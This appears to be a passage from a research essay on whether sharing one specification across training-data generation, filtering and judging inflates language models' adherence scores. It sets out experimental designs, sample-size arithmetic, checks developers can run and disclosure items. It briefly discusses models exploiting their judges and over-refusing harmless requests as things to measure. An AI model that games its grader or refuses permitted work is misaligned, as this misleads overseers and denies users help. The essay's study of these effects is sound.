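| B | B | Text new to the pipeline | Same text throughout |

Every arm needs the same amount of training data after filtering, but judges differ in strictness. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), three judges accepted 76%, 72% and 44% of a set of edited images. At those rates, 10,000 answers would leave one arm with 7,600 examples and another with 4,400, and the first might do better only because it had more data. The generator should therefore keep producing answers until every arm has, say, 5,000 accepted examples with the same mix of topics. Researchers should still publish the acceptance rates, because keeping 44% of the answers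 is stricter selection than keeping 76%, even when the totals match.

The two kinds of judge should also be about equally accurate. Bell and colleagues trained a small model using its untrained version as the judge, and the trained model beat the original in 89.2% of comparisons. With a larger GPT model as the judge, the figure was 94.7%. The judge from the same family was also the weaker judge, so we can't tell from these results what the family relationship contributed.

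A few extra runs would make the results easier to interpret. All eight arms have a filter, so two unfiltered arms, one for each spec, would show what filtering does. Training one arm twice with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance. Planting a known mistake in spec A, such as the CPR clause, would show whether the experiment can detect it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes similar controls for detecting changes in a model's behaviour.

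#### How separate the two teams are

Separate teams can still make the same mistakes. Engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and a vote decides the output. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment on the method with AI agents in place of student programmers. They ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the document that all the agents worked from.

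Teams A and B could likewise misread the same sentence in the statement of intent. Writing the programs separately still helped, because a majority vote among three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The teams should at least avoid drafting their specs with the same AI model, since its tendencies would show up in both texts.

### Grading the arms

Two judges, one from each model family, grade the answers from every arm under both specs. Human experts (in this example, perhaps estate lawyers) grade the same answers against the statement of intent, without seeing the specs, the judges' verdicts or which arm each answer came from.

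Hiding the specs from the experts matters because a single document can influence many others. Berlin and Swanda at Cisco generate classification prompts, labelling guidelines, customer documentation and test suites from one definition for each category. This keeps the materials consistent, but people who label by such guidelines will repeat the definition's mistakes.

Some of the test prompts should describe situations that neither team considered, such as an agent finding a dead man's bank password while searching his email for invoices. To measure variety, each model answers every prompt several times. The experts discard the unacceptable answers and sort the rest by what they would lead the user to do, so five wordings of one refusal count as one kind of answer.

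### What each view predicts

If the defenders of a shared spec are right, the judge's scores will exceed the experts' by about the same amount whether or not the generator and judge use the same text. The experts will rate the shared-spec models at least as highly as the others, because a generator and a judge with the same text don't apply conflicting standards. Any advantage will also persist in unfamiliar situations.

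Critics who suspect contamination expect the gap between the judge and the experts to widen when the same specification is used throughout the pipeline, and to be widest when the judge is also from the generator's model family. They also expect much of the gain to disappear when the judge uses the other specification, and the experts to see little gain under either.

Critics of filtering expect fewer kinds of acceptable answer in the filtered arms than in the unfiltered ones, even if every score is accurate. Their prediction is less clear about the effect of using the same spec to generate and grade. If spec A leads the generator to write mostly refusals and the judge to prefer them, using it for both steps reduces variety further. But filtering with a different spec can remove more answers, because an answer written from spec B then has to satisfy spec A as well. For example, the next-of-kin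 advice might survive when team B's spec is used for both steps but be removed when team A's spec is used to filter.

### A five-point example

Suppose the models that use one spec throughout score 94% with the judge and 86% with the experts, a gap of 8 points. In the comparison group, the examples come from one spec, and the filter and test come from the other. Suppose those models score 88% with the judge and 85% with the experts, a gap of 3 points. The 5-point difference between the gaps is attributable to sharing a spec.

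Sharing the spec raised the model's score by 6 points with the judge but by only 1 point with the experts. The 3-point gap between judge and experts that remains with separate specs must have causes other than sharing, such as a lenient judge or a mistake that both teams made.

Let $G_{gft}$ be the judge's score minus the experts' score for a model with generation spec $g$ and filter spec $f$, tested under spec $t$. The effect of sharing is then

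$$\Delta = \frac{G_{AAA} + G_{BBB}}{2} - \frac{G_{BAA} + G_{ABB}}{2}$$

Each spec fills each role once on both sides of the subtraction. Differences in how easy the specs are to pass or how well the teams write therefore largely cancel out, as does any consistent strictness among the experts. Replacing the second pair with $G_{ABA}$ and $G_{BAB}$ would measure the effect of changing the filter's text instead of the generator's.

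#### How many prompts and how many specs

Telling a score of 94% from one of 89%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 480 prompts per arm in a simple two-sided comparison:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.94 \times 0.06 + 0.89 \times 0.11)}{0.05^2} \approx 480$$

This follows the sample-size formula that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. Detecting a difference between two gaps generally takes more prompts, because the experts' verdicts are noisy too. If the judge and the experts disagree on a share $d$ of answers and the gap is $g$, the variance per answer is $d - g^2$. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, which introduces a tool that generates and scores tests from one written spec, reports that the tool's model judges typically agreed with people 80–90% of the time. Detecting the 5-point difference between the gaps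 would take about 600 prompts per arm at 90% agreement and about 1,230 at 80%.

Giving every arm the same prompts reduces these numbers, because hard prompts tend to be hard for all the models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this pairing, combined with averaging over repeated answers, can reveal differences several times smaller. Using several prompts about the same clause increases the numbers, because those prompts aren't independent evidence. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage.

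Showing that sharing a specification is harmless would be even harder. A result consistent with an effect of either 0 or 5 points wouldn't be enough. Defenders of sharing would have to decide in advance how small an effect counts as negligible, and if they chose 2 points, the experiment would need roughly six times as many prompts.

Testing more prompts doesn't make up for having only two specs. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, scores varied about four times as much between independently generated rubrics as between repeated judgments with the same rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) reports that the verdict on 27 of 45 hard cases depended on which of several rubrics generated by Claude Opus the researchers used. Suppose the true effect of sharing a spec varies between pairs of specs with a standard deviation of 4 points. A single pair could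 then show a 5-point effect largely by chance, whereas the average over six pairs would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Six short policies on different topics, each written by two teams, would therefore be more informative than one pair of long ones.

Most of the money would go to expert graders. *SpecAlign* puts the cost of a successful training example at about $0.038, so 40,000 examples would cost around $1,500, plus the cost of failed attempts and training. If three experts each graded 1,000 answers from every arm at five minutes an answer, they would need 2,000 hours in total. Non-expert graders would cost less but might not be worth hiring, because Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, found that a model with a simple rubric sometimes matched or beat them for less than a thousandth of the cost. They still advise checking model graders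 against experts.

### Checks on a working pipeline

A developer can use any of the following checks to find some of the same problems in an existing pipeline without waiting for this experiment.

| Check | What it can detect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold some clauses from training | Gains limited to the rules the model was trained on | The other clauses already imply the withheld ones |
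| Grade with a second text | Mistakes in the first text's wording | The second text is a copy of the first |
| Use a judge from another model family | Misreadings and tastes peculiar to one family | Both families make the same mistake |
| Calibrate the judge on human labels | How often the judge is wrong, and in which direction | The labellers see the verdicts first |
| Audit rejected examples | Good answers that the filter discards | The generator never wrote the good answer |
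| Track variety | Acceptable kinds of answer becoming rarer | New wording passes for a new kind of answer |

Withholding some clauses from training comes closest to the eight-arm result and costs far less. A lower score on the withheld clauses doesn't prove that the other scores are inflated, because some rules are hard to guess. The developer should therefore compare the judge's scores with human labels on both sets. A wider gap between them on the trained clauses would suggest that the model had learned what the judge accepts. Few companies would release a model that had never seen an important safety rule, so developers would probably run this check on a smaller copy.

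A multiple-choice test can be scored without a judge, so there is no risk of a judge misreading the answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes one with 678 scenarios covering all 35 articles of a constitution. Each scenario offers four actions that look defensible, but only one follows the relevant article. The answer key still comes from the constitution, so it repeats any mistakes in it.

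#### What a second text can and can't show

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested how well success under one rubric carries over to another. They took answers to 105 medical questions and had a model edit each one to pass every criterion in a model-written rubric. They then graded the edited answers with expert-written rubrics. At best, the edits fixed 11% of the expert criteria that the answers had been failing, and for two of the three rubric-writing models the gain was indistinguishable from zero. When they edited answers to fail the model-written rubric instead, the answers failed 55–70% of the expert criteria they had been passing.

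Scoring with a second spec is therefore better for confirming that a model has got worse than that it has improved. If a model's score rises under the training spec but not under the second one, the first score may be inflated, or the two specs may reward different things. Human labels on the answers where the specs disagree can show which explanation is right. The rubrics in this study didn't come from a common statement of intent, so scores should agree more under two well-made specs that do.

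The easiest way to ruin this check is to copy the first spec. If the second team is short of time and paraphrases it, or asks a model to, the two scores will agree closely even where the first spec is wrong. To guard against this, the developer can have the second team answer some difficult cases, such as the unconscious friend by the pool, before it reads the first spec. If the team's spec later requires the vague advice that its own answers avoided, the team probably copied that clause.

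#### Judges, labels and rejected answers

Changing the model family is easy, but the new judge may repeat some of the old one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. The best available second judge may therefore share more errors with the first than a weaker one would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of judge from another vendor was wrong in many of the same cases. Panels of judges have the same limitation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that their ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

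Before paying for labels, a developer can test a judge on answers whose quality is obvious. Lin had judges mark a set of official answers, which should get nearly full marks, and an empty answer sheet, which should get none. For account security, the developer could use a careful answer to a next-of-kin request as the good example and a password reset as the bad one. A judge that fails this test isn't ready to filter data, though passing it is only weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

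The labels have to be blind, meaning that people label the answers without seeing the judge's scores. To validate *SpecAlign*'s compliance scores, two PhD students looked at the judge's scores and said whether they agreed, and their majority view matched the judge 96.9% of the time. On four other benchmarks, they labelled the answers themselves and matched the judge 94–100% of the time, so seeing the scores first may have done little harm in the compliance check. It would be riskier with a clause as open as "a lawful alternative". With blind labels, the developer can correct the score for the judge's known error rates.

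An audit of rejected examples can show what kinds of compliant answers the filter removes, though developers may be tempted to skip it because those examples never reach the model. In the earlier case of 1,000 filtered answers, 40 of the 180 rejects complied with the spec, and an expert who read them might notice that many of those 40 gave next-of-kin advice. Reading 200 rejects at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. If the generator rarely writes such advice, however, few rejects will contain it, so the developer should also ask experts what answers they expected to see.

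Tracking variety requires experts to sort repeated answers from the trained model, as in the experiment. The variety measure in *SpecAlign* covers the wording of the prompts, not the answers, and a model could respond to a varied set of prompts with the same refusal every time.

A developer who finds that the model is exploiting its judge can also hide some criteria at each training step to reduce the exploitation, but this doesn't measure how much of it there is.

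### What developers should disclose

Outsiders can't run most of these checks, so they depend on what developers publish. In the post *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposes that developers report an evaluation for every behaviour in the spec or explain why there isn't one. Chan also wants them to publish results from after release, describe how they measured them, and keep a public record of serious violations.

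Chan also asks developers to describe how they produce adherence to the spec. They could state the level of adherence they are aiming for, who is responsible for it and, in general terms, how the spec influences the training data. Chan accepts that companies may treat the details of data generation as trade secrets. But to interpret a score, an outsider would only need to know whether the same text and the same model family were used for both generating and grading, and disclosing that would reveal very little.

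Chan warns that adherence scores may mislead even when they are accurate. The difference between 95% and 98% may be meaningless, and a low score may reflect a behaviour that is hard to instil. Pressure to publish high scores could also lead companies to write vaguer specs or leave out difficult behaviours. A vague clause would raise scores because it is easier to satisfy and gives the judge more room to grade leniently.

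To interpret a published adherence figure, an outsider needs to know:

- which version of the spec the developer used for generation, filtering, reward and testing
- which model did each of those jobs, and which of them belong to the same family
- who or what wrote the test prompts, and whether training covered the clauses they test
- how many prompts and clauses the figure covers, with a margin of error that allows for related prompts
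- how often the judge wrongly passes or fails this particular model's answers, according to people who labelled them blind
- whether those people worked from the spec or from a separate statement of what its writers wanted
- what share of the training examples the filter rejected, and how many of the rejects were good
- how often the model refuses harmless requests, reported separately from violations
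- how the developer set up the model for the test, including any tools and safeguards.

The names of the models matter because a developer may use "independent" loosely. *SpecAlign* describes GPT-5.2, one of the raters that validated its training pairs, as separate from the judges used to generate the data, but its cost breakdown lists GPT-5.2 as the model behind both judges. Refusals need their own figure because a single total can hide opposite failures. In Microsoft's example of a travel-planning agent, the same five scenarios produced 40% over-refusal and 60% policy violations. The last item matches OpenAI's guidance that third-party evaluators should describe the safeguards, the testing set-up and the effort they allowed.

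Companies already publish some of this information. OpenAI named the grader it used for its Model Spec scores and released the test suite, but an outsider would still need the grader's error rate on each model's real answers and an account of how the Model Spec shaped the training data. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model "adheres well to its constitution", but that statement by itself provides none of the items on the list.
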